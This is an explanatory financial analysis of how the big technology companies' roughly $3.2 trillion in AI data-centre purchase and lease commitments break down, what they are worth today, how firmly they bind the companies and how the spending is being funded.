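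Meta discloses payments by calendar year. The figures below come from Meta's March note, Arkolith's account of Meta's June filing and 金融界's report on Meta's September filing. They cover non-cancellable purchase contracts and exclude leases.

| Meta, $ billion | Total | Due in rest of 2026 | Due in 2027 | Due after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 237.7 | 42.3 | 47.7 | 147.8 |
| 30 June 2026 | 349.3 | 53.5 | 81.7 | 214.1 |
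| 30 September 2026 | 454.5 | no figure | 121.4 | no figure |

The amount Meta owes in 2027 rose two and a half times in six months, faster than its total commitments. Meta has therefore been signing many contracts with payments due soon. Even so, about 60% of the June total was due after 2027.

The leases spread payments over a much longer period, in some cases several decades. Meta expects the $68 billion of leases it signed in July to start in 2027 and 2028. No comparable public schedule covers all five companies together, so any yearly breakdown of the $3.2 trillion involves guesswork.

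### What the payments are worth today

Accountants discount future lease payments to their present value when a lease starts, and the same method works for the total. At 5% interest, a company that owes $1 billion in 30 years could cover it by investing about $231 million today.

For equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

Present value = (yearly payment ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ)

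Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. For example, $400 billion paid evenly over 30 years is $13.3 billion a year. At a 5% interest rate, those payments are worth about $205 billion today, just over half of the $400 billion.

Applying the formula to the whole tally requires assumptions about timing. In the estimate below, the companies pay for the $1.9 trillion of purchases evenly over five years, and the $1.3 trillion of leases start in two years and run for 15 years each. The interest rate is 5%, close to the 4.8% average on the dollar bonds Alphabet issued in early 2026, which had an average life of 15 years.

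| Interest rate | Leases, present value | Purchases, present value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $890 billion | $1,690 billion | $2,580 billion |
| 5% | $815 billion | $1,645 billion | $2,460 billion |
| 6% | $750 billion | $1,600 billion | $2,350 billion |

Discounting at 5% reduces the value of the leases by 37% and that of the purchases by 13%. The length of the leases affects the result about as much as the interest rate does. The discounted total would be about $2.56 trillion with ten-year leases and about $2.31 trillion with 25-year leases. Across all these assumptions, the total is worth between about $2.3 trillion and $2.6 trillion in today's money.

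Discounting also narrows the gap between the new leases and the old ones. Reuters described the $1.09 trillion of future rent as nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities already on the companies' books, but only the $285 billion is a discounted figure. If the new leases also run for 15 years and the companies discount them at 5%, they will add about $750 billion to balance sheets as they start, or roughly 2.6 times the existing liabilities.

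## What is the money buying, and why did the orders grow so fast?

Most of the $1.9 trillion of purchase orders is for computing equipment and its parts, and most of the $1.3 trillion of leases is for data centre buildings. The companies report chips, memory and networking gear together, so nobody can split the total precisely among them. The orders grew so fast mainly because the companies, especially Alphabet, began reserving suppliers' output years ahead.

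### What each company has ordered

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the September filings of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. The table below uses those figures and the totals given earlier. The last two rows show how much of Bloomberg's total is left for Microsoft and Oracle, assuming Bloomberg counted all three of Amazon's lines.

| Commitment, 30 September 2026 | $ billion | What it covers |
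|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, contracts with over a year left | 802.1 | Mostly reserved production of data centre equipment and components, plus energy and content |
| Alphabet, shorter contracts | 122.3 | Mostly open purchase orders |
| Alphabet, future leases | 130.5 | Mostly data centres and energy |
| Meta, non-cancellable contracts | 454.5 | Mostly cloud capacity, servers, networking gear, energy and consumer hardware |
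| Meta, future leases | 355.7 | Mostly data centres |
| Amazon, property and equipment | 159.6 | No further breakdown |
| Amazon, other purchases | 94.8 | Energy, digital content and software |
| Amazon, future leases | 164.9 | No further breakdown |
| Microsoft and Oracle, purchases | about 250 | By subtraction |
| Microsoft and Oracle, future leases | about 650 | By subtraction |

Microsoft and Oracle account for about half of all the leases, and Alphabet and Meta account for nearly three-quarters of the purchases. Amazon's purchases look small partly because its total leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel, whereas Alphabet's includes open purchase orders.

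**Chips, memory and networking.** The companies seldom name their suppliers. 凤凰网's summary of the Wall Street Journal's August analysis mentions memory chips and Nvidia's processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory for AI processors. Alphabet and Amazon also design their own AI chips but rely on outside manufacturers, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to produce them. They must secure factory time and memory for these chips, whereas Nvidia does much of that work for companies that buy its processors.

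Meta's contracts with cloud providers are for ready-to-use computing power. The price covers chips, buildings, electricity and the provider's profit, so these contracts don't fit any single category of equipment.

**Buildings.** A data centre lease usually pays for the building, its cooling and its electrical systems. One of Meta's largest projects is Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029 for about $12.3 billion, with options to extend to as long as 20 years. The commitment covers only the first four years, at about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion.

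**Electricity.** Alphabet's energy contracts run for three to 26 years, but fixed electricity purchases are probably a small part of the total because power costs much less than the machines that use it. A data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $530 million a year, while the computers would cost tens of billions of dollars.

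Alphabet is also paying to get new power supplies built. In March 2026 it completed its $5.9 billion purchase of Intersect, a renewable energy developer, to speed up its energy and data centre projects. It also guarantees other companies' orders for power equipment with long delivery times. The most it could have to pay under those guarantees rose from $5.7 billion in December to $7.6 billion in June.

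### How a long-term supply agreement works

A customer ordinarily orders a quantity of equipment, and the supplier delivers it months later. In a long-term supply agreement, the customer promises to buy for several years, and the supplier reserves part of its future production in return. These promises help chip and memory makers justify new factories, which take years and billions of dollars to build.

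Switching from short contracts to longer ones can multiply a company's commitments without changing what it spends each year. Suppose a company uses $20 billion of memory a year and orders one year ahead, so its commitments for memory are $20 billion. If it then signs a five-year agreement for the same yearly amount, those commitments rise to $100 billion.

Alphabet appears to have made this kind of switch in the first half of 2026. Over that period, the long contracts in the notes to its accounts grew from $7.7 billion of content licences to $707.0 billion. Alphabet attributed the "significant majority" of the new total to agreements that reserve production capacity for its data centre equipment and for components it holds as inventory. In June these agreements ran until 2030. By September they ran until 2032, with most of the payments due by the end of 2031.

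### Alphabet's $500 billion quarter

Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by nearly $500 billion between March and June. Contracts with more than a year left account for at least $396 billion, or about 80%, of that increase. The share would be that low only if all $311 billion of March commitments were already in contracts that long. Alphabet very probably had tens of billions of dollars in shorter orders in March, as it did the previous September, so the true share is likely well over 90%.

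Alphabet has not published the number of agreements, the suppliers or the prices. A few very large contracts could explain most of the rise.

Some of the reserved components will go into machines that Alphabet sells. It began recording revenue from sales of complete Tensor Processing Unit systems in the same quarter. These sales give Alphabet a reason to order more components than its own data centres need. It is unclear how many more, because its inventory figures cover only parts that have already arrived, and most of the reserved parts won't arrive for years.

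Commitments rose by another $113.4 billion between July and September, and $95.1 billion of that came from the longer contracts. Part of this rise may reflect a change in how Alphabet counts contracts whose price or quantity can vary. In June it counted only the minimum, but according to Sean, the September note uses the contractual maximum. That change would not affect the second-quarter jump, which came before it.

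### Did shortages cause the rush?

Shortages should raise prices and push buyers to reserve scarce parts early, and both happened in 2026. In February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said the "whole supply chain" for memory chips was constrained, according to Business Insider's *Google Deepmind CEO says the memory shortage is creating an AI 'choke point'*. He added that Google was short of some key components even though it produces its own AI chips. Microsoft warns investors that it may be able to get scarce supplies only by signing long-term purchase commitments, which links the shortages to the new contracts.

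Higher prices explain little of the growth. Particle.news' *Tech Giants Map $725 Billion AI Buildout* reported that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to more expensive components, including storage chips. Those higher prices added about 15% to what would have been a $165 billion plan. By comparison, Alphabet's purchase commitments grew almost tenfold in a year.

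### Did customers want more than the companies could supply?

If customer demand were the main cause of the growth in orders, sales and yearly spending should have risen too. Sales did rise quickly. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% and credited strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 37% in the same quarter, its fastest growth in four years.

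Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company "supply constrained" in February, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*. Executives have an interest in describing their products as sold out, but Alphabet's spending supports his claim. S&P Global reported in July that the company was renting cloud capacity from others, at a higher cost than running its own, and expected this to reduce its profit margins. It would have little reason to do that if it had spare machines.

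Alphabet may have waited for customers to commit before making its own commitments to suppliers. Google Cloud's backlog of signed customer contracts doubled to $460 billion in the first quarter, just before Alphabet placed its large orders in the second.

But demand can't explain why commitments grew so much faster than spending. The table below shows Alphabet's purchase commitments divided by its capex, annualized from the first nine months of each year.

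| Alphabet | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $93.7 billion | $924.4 billion | 9.9 times |
| Capex, yearly rate | $84.8 billion | $176.0 billion | 2.1 times |
| Months of capex that the commitments would cover | 13 | 63 | 4.8 times |

Alphabet roughly doubled its yearly spending and ordered almost five times as far ahead. These two changes multiply to give the tenfold rise. The measure is approximate because some commitments, such as energy and parts for resale, will never count as capex. Alphabet also expects its capex to rise again in 2027, so the contracts would cover less than 63 months of its future spending.

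### Did the companies rush because their rivals did?

If Alphabet reserves a large part of the memory industry's output until 2031, less remains for Meta and Microsoft, which then have a reason to sign early too. Fear of being left short can spread this way from one buyer to the next, even if each would prefer to wait.

If this happened, we would expect several companies to have signed large contracts within a short time, including some with few outside customers. Meta fits this pattern because it has no large cloud business, yet its non-cancellable contracts almost doubled between March and September. The table shows when those payments are due.

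| Meta's non-cancellable contracts, $ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due in the rest of 2026 | 42.3 | 45.9 | +3.6 |
| Due in 2027 | 47.7 | 121.4 | +73.7 |
| Due after 2027 | 147.8 | 287.3 | +139.5 |

Almost two-thirds of the increase falls due after 2027. Meta's own AI plans could explain this even if it didn't fear its rivals. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that Meta expected "to continue investing aggressively" in its core business and new AI projects.

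Amazon fits the pattern less well. It budgeted more for capex in 2026 than Alphabet did, but its property and equipment contracts include only about $82 billion due after 2027. Alphabet has $711.0 billion of purchase commitments due more than a year ahead. The gap is large even allowing for Amazon's narrower definition, although the two companies face the same shortages and compete for the same customers. Rivalry may have added to the rush, but it did not lead every company to order equally far ahead.

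### Why ordering further ahead explains most of the growth

The change in contracts best explains both the mix and the timing of Alphabet's orders. In September, only $213.4 billion of its $924.4 billion in commitments was due within 12 months, whereas a year earlier most of a much smaller total was. At least 80% of the year's increase is therefore in payments more than a year away. If Alphabet had simply needed more equipment straight away, most of the new commitments would fall due soon.

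A switch to longer contracts should also produce a sudden jump followed by slower growth, because a company can reserve the next five years' supply only once. Alphabet's commitments followed this pattern, with a huge jump in the second quarter and a much smaller rise in the third. The shortage had not ended by then. *Topic Overview* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, still describes demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. Two quarters are too few to be sure of the pattern, since a single new agreement could produce another jump.

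Strong demand led Alphabet to spend about twice as much each year, and shortages also gave it a reason to secure several years of supply at once. Much of the rise in its commitments is therefore spending that it would probably have planned even without the shortages, but would not yet have put under contract. Some of it may be additional spending, because securing more parts lets a company build more data centres.

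### The cost of a gigawatt

Engineers measure AI data centres by the electricity they can use, because power limits how many chips can run at once. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs about $41 billion in the US. The estimate scales up the $8.2 billion cost of a typical 200-megawatt site for training AI models.

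| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Share | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networking and other computing equipment | two-thirds | $27 billion |
| Land, buildings and power infrastructure | one-third | $14 billion |

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, estimated the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, at more than $30 billion, according to IT之家. The two estimates may cover different equipment, so the gap between them does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about prices.

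### Why $3.2 trillion does not mean 78 gigawatts

Many of the commitments pay for using a site over many years, while $41 billion per gigawatt is the cost of building and equipping a site once. Dividing $3.2 trillion by $41 billion therefore gives a misleading figure of 78 gigawatts.

A longer lease on the same building adds more to a company's commitments. Suppose a developer spends $13.7 billion, a third of $41 billion, on a one-gigawatt building and wants to recover the cost with 8% interest. Leaving aside maintenance, the rent would be about $1.6 billion a year on a 15-year lease, or $24 billion in total. On a 30-year lease, it would be about $1.2 billion a year, or $36.5 billion in total, which is about 50% more. At those rents, $1.3 trillion would pay for 54 gigawatts of buildings on 15-year leases, or 36 gigawatts on 30-year leases.

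The tenant must also fill the building with computers and replace them as they age. If a set of computers costs $27.3 billion and lasts five years, a one-gigawatt site needs three sets in 15 years, for about $82 billion. The building would add $13.7 billion and electricity about $8 billion at the price used earlier. The total for 15 years is about $104 billion, before interest and other running costs. At that cost, $3.2 trillion would pay for 31 gigawatts instead of 78.

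The lower figure is not a forecast either, because the companies have not yet ordered most of the computers they would install in the late 2030s, and some of their commitments pay for content, consumer hardware or chips for resale. A better calculation would match each year's equipment deliveries to the buildings that will hold them, but the companies do not publish enough detail for that.

### How much capacity is coming, and what limits it?

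The companies' public targets are mostly older than the latest contracts, and they measure different things, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total for the five companies. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2025 that the company had added 3.8 gigawatts of power in 12 months and was on track to double its total by 2027. Microsoft announced the same month that it would roughly double its data centre footprint in two years. In January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of building tens of gigawatts this decade.

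The five companies' capex could reach $828 billion in 2026, roughly enough for 20 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt. The actual number of gigawatts would be lower if some of the money goes to Amazon's warehouses, replacement servers and sites that will open later, and higher if the companies put some servers in rented buildings, because developers pay to construct those.

For the whole US industry, Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts after that. The work up to 2032 would cost about $10.3 trillion, including early spending on the later sites. That spending would average 3.6% of US economic output a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or motorway booms took. At full power, the 183 gigawatts of capacity would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as all American homes use now.

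The need for that much electricity is one reason to doubt that all the planned data centres will open on time. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites are as important to the expansion as better chips and models. Many existing data centres would need extensive rebuilding to take AI equipment, which uses far more power in the same space.

Local opposition is growing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. So far, AIAIAI.FYI lists only eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, while Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI sites that are operating or under construction. The list of eight is probably incomplete,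 and opponents can delay projects without stopping them.

Equipment can take a long time to enter service, and Alphabet's accounts show how much is waiting. The value of its assets not yet in service, including data centres under construction and machines awaiting assembly, rose from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $145.3 billion in September 2026. That increase equals about half of its capex over the same nine months. It does not prove that Alphabet is short of power or buildings, because a company building this quickly will always have many unfinished projects. Rijo calculates that Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion between October and December to meet its 2026 budget, up from $51.4 billion in the previous three months.

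## How firmly are the companies bound?

The companies cannot cancel most of the $3.2 trillion on their own, but they can get out of many contracts by renegotiating, finding someone else to take the chips or the building, or paying a fee. Getting out costs little while computing capacity is scarce and a great deal when it is plentiful, which is when a company would most want to leave.

Axios cautions that the commitments "could theoretically be renegotiated". *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*, 董's Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's August count, describes the vast majority as irrevocable. Both can be right, because neither side can end a non-cancellable contract alone, but the two can agree to change it. How firmly the contract binds a company then depends on what the supplier or landlord would want in return for changing it.

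### Which contracts are hardest to leave?

The companies publish only short descriptions of their contracts, so ranking the contracts by how firmly they bind involves some judgement. Leases probably bind the companies most tightly, because they last longest and the tenant cannot move the building to where someone else needs it.

| Contract, hardest to leave first | Amount in the tally | What a company owes if it no longer needs the goods |
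|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable leases | About $1.3 trillion | Rent for the whole term, minus anything a subtenant pays |
| Take-or-pay energy contracts | No separate total | The minimum payment, or a termination fee |
| Long-term supply agreements | Most of Alphabet's $802.1 billion | The guaranteed purchases, minus anything it earns by reselling them |
| Open purchase orders | Most of Alphabet's $122.3 billion | Anything from nothing to the full price, depending on the order |

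Alphabet reported in June that its future leases had "non-cancelable lease terms between one and 26 years". A tenant with such a lease must pay the rent even if the building is empty. Oracle is especially exposed. 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters lease count, puts Oracle's future leases at $260 billion, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle warns that these terms may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer signed up for five years and Oracle leased the building for 15, two-thirds of the rent would come due after the customer could leave.

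A short lease can also be harder to leave than it looks. Meta is committed for four years at Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre, but 董 reports that Meta also promised to cover a shortfall in what the project's bondholders are owed if it leaves early. Meta recorded no liability for that promise because it thought a payment unlikely.

Energy contracts can last as long as leases, but they often let a company leave for a fee. As of June, Alphabet's contracts had terms of two to 26 years, with obligations through 2054. They generally included take-or-pay minimum purchases and "substantive termination fees". Accountants call a penalty "substantive" when it is large enough to influence whether a party leaves.

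Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. Suppose a company must buy 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, a total of $420 million, but its data centre needs only 3 terawatt-hours. If the contract lets the company resell the other 4 and the market price is $40 per megawatt-hour, it recovers $160 million. The electricity it uses then costs $260 million, or about $87 per megawatt-hour.

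Alphabet's supply agreements are shorter than its longest leases but involve far more money. In June, it described the long contracts in its notes, most of them supply agreements, as "fixed or guaranteed commitments". It has also backed some of them with standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the supplier if Alphabet does not. Sean reports $4.5 billion of these in the September total.

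The $802.1 billion includes contractual maximums that Alphabet might never have to pay, so some of it is less firm than the rest. Amazon and Meta count only the minimum where terms can vary, so their totals are a better guide to what they must pay.

Open purchase orders are the easiest commitments to get out of, and Amazon can generally cancel its own. But even if Alphabet could cancel all $122.3 billion of its shorter contracts, the $3 trillion total would fall by only 4%.

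Meta calls its $454.5 billion of purchase contracts non-cancellable. Those contracts and the $1.3 trillion of leases make up about 55% of the tally. Alphabet's longer contracts account for another 25%, though Alphabet may not owe the maximum on them.

### The ways out and what they cost

The table below shows the cost of five ways an invented company could get out of its commitments. The company has ordered $10 billion of memory chips and has ten years left on a data centre lease at $1 billion a year.

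| Way out | What happens | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | The supplier cuts the order to $7 billion of chips and charges 10% more for them | $0.7 billion |
| Delay | The supplier delivers the chips, and the company pays, two years later | Any fee the supplier charges; at 5% interest, the delay itself saves about $0.9 billion |
| Subletting | Another tenant takes the building at 70% of the rent | $3 billion over ten years |
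| Resale | The company takes the chips and sells them after prices fall by 40% | $4 billion |
| Termination fee | The landlord accepts two years' rent to end the lease | $2 billion |

Refusing the chips might cost the company as much as reselling them. US sales law generally lets a seller claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, which in this example is also $4 billion. Contracts with Asian chipmakers may follow other countries' laws or set their own penalties.

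The cost of getting out of a contract depends mainly on the market. During a shortage, a memory maker can sell the chips to another customer and may be glad to cancel an old contract that set a lower price. If demand for AI collapses, the supplier has no other buyer and a strong reason to enforce the contract. Several companies would also try to sublet buildings and resell chips at the same time, which would push prices down further.

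The largest customers still have bargaining power, because a supplier that sues Alphabet or Meta risks losing future orders from that company. But suppliers and developers may have less freedom to ease the terms than they appear to. They can borrow against these contracts, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis summarised by Axios, and their lenders may resist any change that reduces the payments.

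Some contracts include ways out, as Meta's $14.7 billion cloud agreement does for capacity that the provider resells. Alphabet's backstops for other companies give it several ways out. If the other company defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the building. Under certain conditions, or after a set period, it can also end the promise by making a "termination payment", the size of which it does not publish. The backstops are outside the tally, but they show the kind of terms that a large company can negotiate.

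A company that abandons a lease before it starts might also lose any money it has prepaid. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet prepaid $835 million on leases that had not started.

### When must a company record a loss?

US accounting rules sometimes require a company to record a loss on goods it has not yet received. The inventory standard, ASC 330, requires this when a company has a firm commitment to buy inventory, cannot cancel it, has not hedged the price and expects to lose money on it. International rules also require companies to record the expected loss before delivery, according to Acadifi's exam-preparation page *How are losses on non-cancellable inventory purchase commitments recognized*.

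Suppose a company orders $10 billion of memory to build into AI systems that it will sell. Before the memory arrives, its value falls to $7 billion, and the company cannot raise its own prices to make up the difference. The company immediately records a $3 billion loss and a $3 billion liability. When the memory arrives, the company records it at $7 billion.

The US rule covers only inventory. PwC's guide to the standard quotes a definition of inventory as goods held for sale, goods being produced for sale, and goods that a company will soon use up in making something to sell. A server that will run in the company's own data centre for five years is not inventory, so if the $10 billion order were for such servers, the company would generally record no loss when their price fell.

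Once the servers arrive, the company must write them down only if it no longer expects the cash they help generate to cover their recorded value. It usually tests a large group of assets together, so if its cloud business is profitable, it may not have to write down servers it overpaid for. The extra cost then reduces profit gradually, through depreciation.

Leases work similarly. A tenant records no loss on an unwanted building before the lease starts. Once it starts, the tenant may have to write down the value of its right to use the building, but it still owes the rent.

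Investors could therefore wait years to learn from a company's accounts that it had ordered too much. Alphabet would probably record its first losses on components for the AI systems it sells, since those count as inventory. If it recorded no losses on its other orders, that would be weak evidence that they were still worth their price.

### Cisco's excess inventory in 2001

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, faced component shortages during the internet boom. It built up stocks and signed longer commitments with suppliers, much as Alphabet has done with AI hardware, but then demand for Cisco's equipment suddenly fell.

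CNN Money's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) reported that Cisco had taken a $2.2 billion charge for excess inventory in the quarter to April 2001. That was almost half of the quarter's $4.7 billion in sales. For the full financial year, its provision for inventory and purchase commitments came to $2.77 billion. Its gross margin on products fell from 64.9% to 47.9%, mainly because of the excess inventory.

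Cisco took the charge for its expected loss on parts it had already bought or promised to buy, not as a penalty for breaking contracts. The provision combines purchased parts with promised ones, so the cost of the commitments alone is unclear.

Of the three precedents, Cisco's is the closest to Alphabet's supply agreements, but Cisco's losses appeared in its accounts sooner than any losses at Alphabet might. The inventory rule applied to Cisco because it bought parts for products it planned to sell. Most of Alphabet's equipment will stay in its own data centres.

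### Meta's abandoned data centres in 2022

Meta recorded about $1.3 billion of charges on data centre assets in 2022, after it cancelled several projects and switched to a design better suited to AI. The charges mainly reflected money it had already spent on its own projects. A company can change plans like these whenever it is willing to lose what it has put in.

Meta's office leases, by contrast, still bound it after it gave up the space. In the same year, it recorded about $2.3 billion of charges as it gave up office space, much of it leased. Those charges reduced the value of the offices in its accounts, but Meta still owed the rent unless it could sublet the space or reach a deal with the landlord.

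### The leases Microsoft dropped in 2025

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data centre leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts and let preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt expire. Most of the capacity Microsoft gave up was therefore never under a binding lease.

The cancelled leases are better evidence of how binding a commitment is, because Microsoft had signed them. According to the analysts, Microsoft justified some cancellations by citing delays in buildings or power. Leases on unfinished buildings often let the tenant leave if the developer misses a deadline, so Microsoft may have left as the contracts allowed rather than broken them. The analysts relied on industry contacts, and the leases are not public.

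This exit could matter for the $1.3 trillion of leases in the tally, since the owners have yet to hand over any of those buildings. Delays are common, and Microsoft lowered its spending estimate in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late. A tenant that no longer wanted a building might use a missed deadline to get out of the lease, but it would lose this option if the developer finished on time.

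Microsoft's cancellations were small by current standards. At the illustrative rent used earlier, a 15-year lease on 200 megawatts of buildings would cost about $5 billion. Microsoft later added almost ten times that amount in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). By August 2026 its future leases had reached $329.1 billion, according to the Reuters count summarised by 中财网. A company can shed a few leases while other tenants are competing for space, but there is no precedent for shedding hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

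### What would a company still owe if it slowed down?

Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warns that equipment orders "could hamper any response to slowing demand". The September filings show that this is a much bigger problem for Alphabet than for Amazon.

If Alphabet had signed nothing new after September 2026, it would still have had to pay for $213.4 billion of purchases in the following 12 months. That is more than its capex budget for 2026, although some of the money is for energy, content and parts for resale. The $711.0 billion due after that would keep its spending close to the current rate until about the end of 2031. The rate could be somewhat lower, because some energy contracts run for decades and the total includes contractual maximums.

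It would therefore be fairly easy for Alphabet to stop its spending from growing. To cut spending far below this year's level, the company would have to resell equipment or persuade suppliers to change their contracts.

Amazon has more room. Sean gives its payments by year for contracts to buy property and equipment:

| Amazon's property and equipment contracts | Payments due |
|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | $14.0 billion |
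| 2027 | $63.9 billion |
| 2028 | $25.2 billion |
| 2029 | $25.4 billion |
| 2030 | $28.9 billion |
| After 2030 | $2.2 billion |

The payments due in 2027 equal about 29% of Amazon's $220 billion capex budget for 2026. Amazon will place many more orders before and during 2027, but it is not yet bound to most of that spending. These figures exclude cancellable orders, for which Amazon may still owe something to suppliers that have already started work.

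Meta falls somewhere in between. It has $121.4 billion of non-cancellable purchases due in 2027, before any rent on new data centres.

Supply agreements limit how far a company can cut its spending over the next five years. Leases last for decades but set a lower minimum on spending, because they cover only part of the cost of a working data centre. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, 15 years of rent would be about a fifth of the cost of renting, equipping and powering it. A company that left the building empty would owe that rent, plus any minimum payments for power, but could avoid buying the computers unless it had already ordered them.

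The cost of a larger retreat would depend on the market at the time. If the five companies transferred a quarter of their commitments, or $800 billion, to others at a 10% discount, they would lose $80 billion. At a 50% discount, they would lose $400 billion, roughly half of what they may spend on capex in 2026.

A general downturn could also add to what Alphabet owes, because companies it has backstopped might stop paying. Alphabet warns investors that if it took over those companies' buildings, it might end up with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

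## How are the companies paying, and who carries the risk?

Alphabet, Meta and Oracle now spend more on data centres and other long-lived assets than their businesses bring in. They cover the gap with savings, borrowing and new shares, and Oracle also wants its suppliers and customers to bear some of the cost. Developers borrow separately to build the data centres that the companies will rent. If AI earns less than investors expect, shareholders will lose first, but losses could also reach bondholders, developers and the developers' lenders.

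### Which companies are short of cash?

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. IT之家 reports that it has turned negative at both Alphabet and Meta, and that Oracle was the first large technology company where AI data centres caused this.

| Company | Latest free cash flow | Capex budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion, July to September | $195–205 billion |
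| Meta | Negative | $305–315 billion, together with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | no figure | See Meta |
| Amazon | no figure | $220 billion |
| Oracle | Negative | no figure |

The joint budget for Meta and Microsoft is what remains of Fitzgerald's October range for four companies after subtracting Alphabet and Amazon.

Alphabet's cash flow changed quickly. The quarterly figures below come from its June filing, Rijo, and Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Some were calculated by subtraction.

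| Alphabet, $ billion | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.2 |
| April–June 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $84.9 billion and its capex was $80.6 billion. The $4.3 billion surplus came entirely from the first three months.

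In the third quarter, capex more than doubled from a year earlier. Operating profit rose 30%, but cash from operations fell 13%, largely because $17.4 billion went into working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold stock and unpaid customer bills. A year earlier, working capital had released $3.8 billion. Without those movements in either quarter, cash from operations would have risen by about a third, to $59.7 billion, enough to cover the capex.

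Some of that shortfall won't recur. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine in July, which is more than half of the quarter's total. But another $3.2 billion went into inventory, probably in large part components for the AI systems it sells. That spending is likely to continue while sales grow.

The shortfall will probably widen. Alphabet still has $63 billion to $73 billion of its 2026 budget to spend between October and December, while its operations have brought in $39 billion to $52 billion a quarter over the past year. The shortfall for those three months could be $11 billion to $34 billion.

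Alphabet's shortfall could be larger still next year. Gerut reports that the company's capex is expected to be $300 billion in 2027. Its operations produced about $180 billion in cash in the 12 months to September. If that grew by 13%, the pace of the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet would be about $100 billion short. Growth of 30% would still leave a gap of more than $65 billion.

### What did Alphabet do with the money it raised?

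Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover its capex. In the first half of the year, it took in about $100 billion from investors after repaying $5.3 billion of old debt.

| Alphabet, January to June 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 84.9 |
| New borrowing, minus repayments | 51.0 |
| New shares | 49.6 |
| Sales of stakes in its subsidiaries | 3.8 |
| Spent on capex | 80.6 |
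| Spent on acquisitions | 33.7 |
| Spent on stakes in private companies, minus sales | 20.4 |
| Spent on dividends and taxes on employees' shares | 17.3 |
| Added to cash and tradable securities | 35.0 |
| Other spending | 2.2 |

Alphabet spent $54 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, including $29.5 billion for the security company Wiz, and put another $35 billion into savings. It then raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter, together more than four times that quarter's shortfall.

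Cash from operations covered 96% of Alphabet's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026. The technology analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, wrote that Alphabet was funding the build-out "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". That overstates the change so far, but it may describe 2027 better.

The share sales were still a sharp break with the past. In the first half of 2025, Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares. It has bought back none in 2026, and in June it sold three kinds of stake:

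- $20.5 billion of ordinary shares to the public, at about $355 and $352 for its two classes
- $10.0 billion of ordinary shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment group
- $19.0 billion of preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary shares

Gerut puts Alphabet's June fundraising at $84.8 billion, but the company had received $49.5 billion by the end of the month. The larger figure probably includes a separate programme that lets Alphabet sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually, mainly to pay taxes on employees' share awards. Alphabet had sold no shares under that programme by 30 June.

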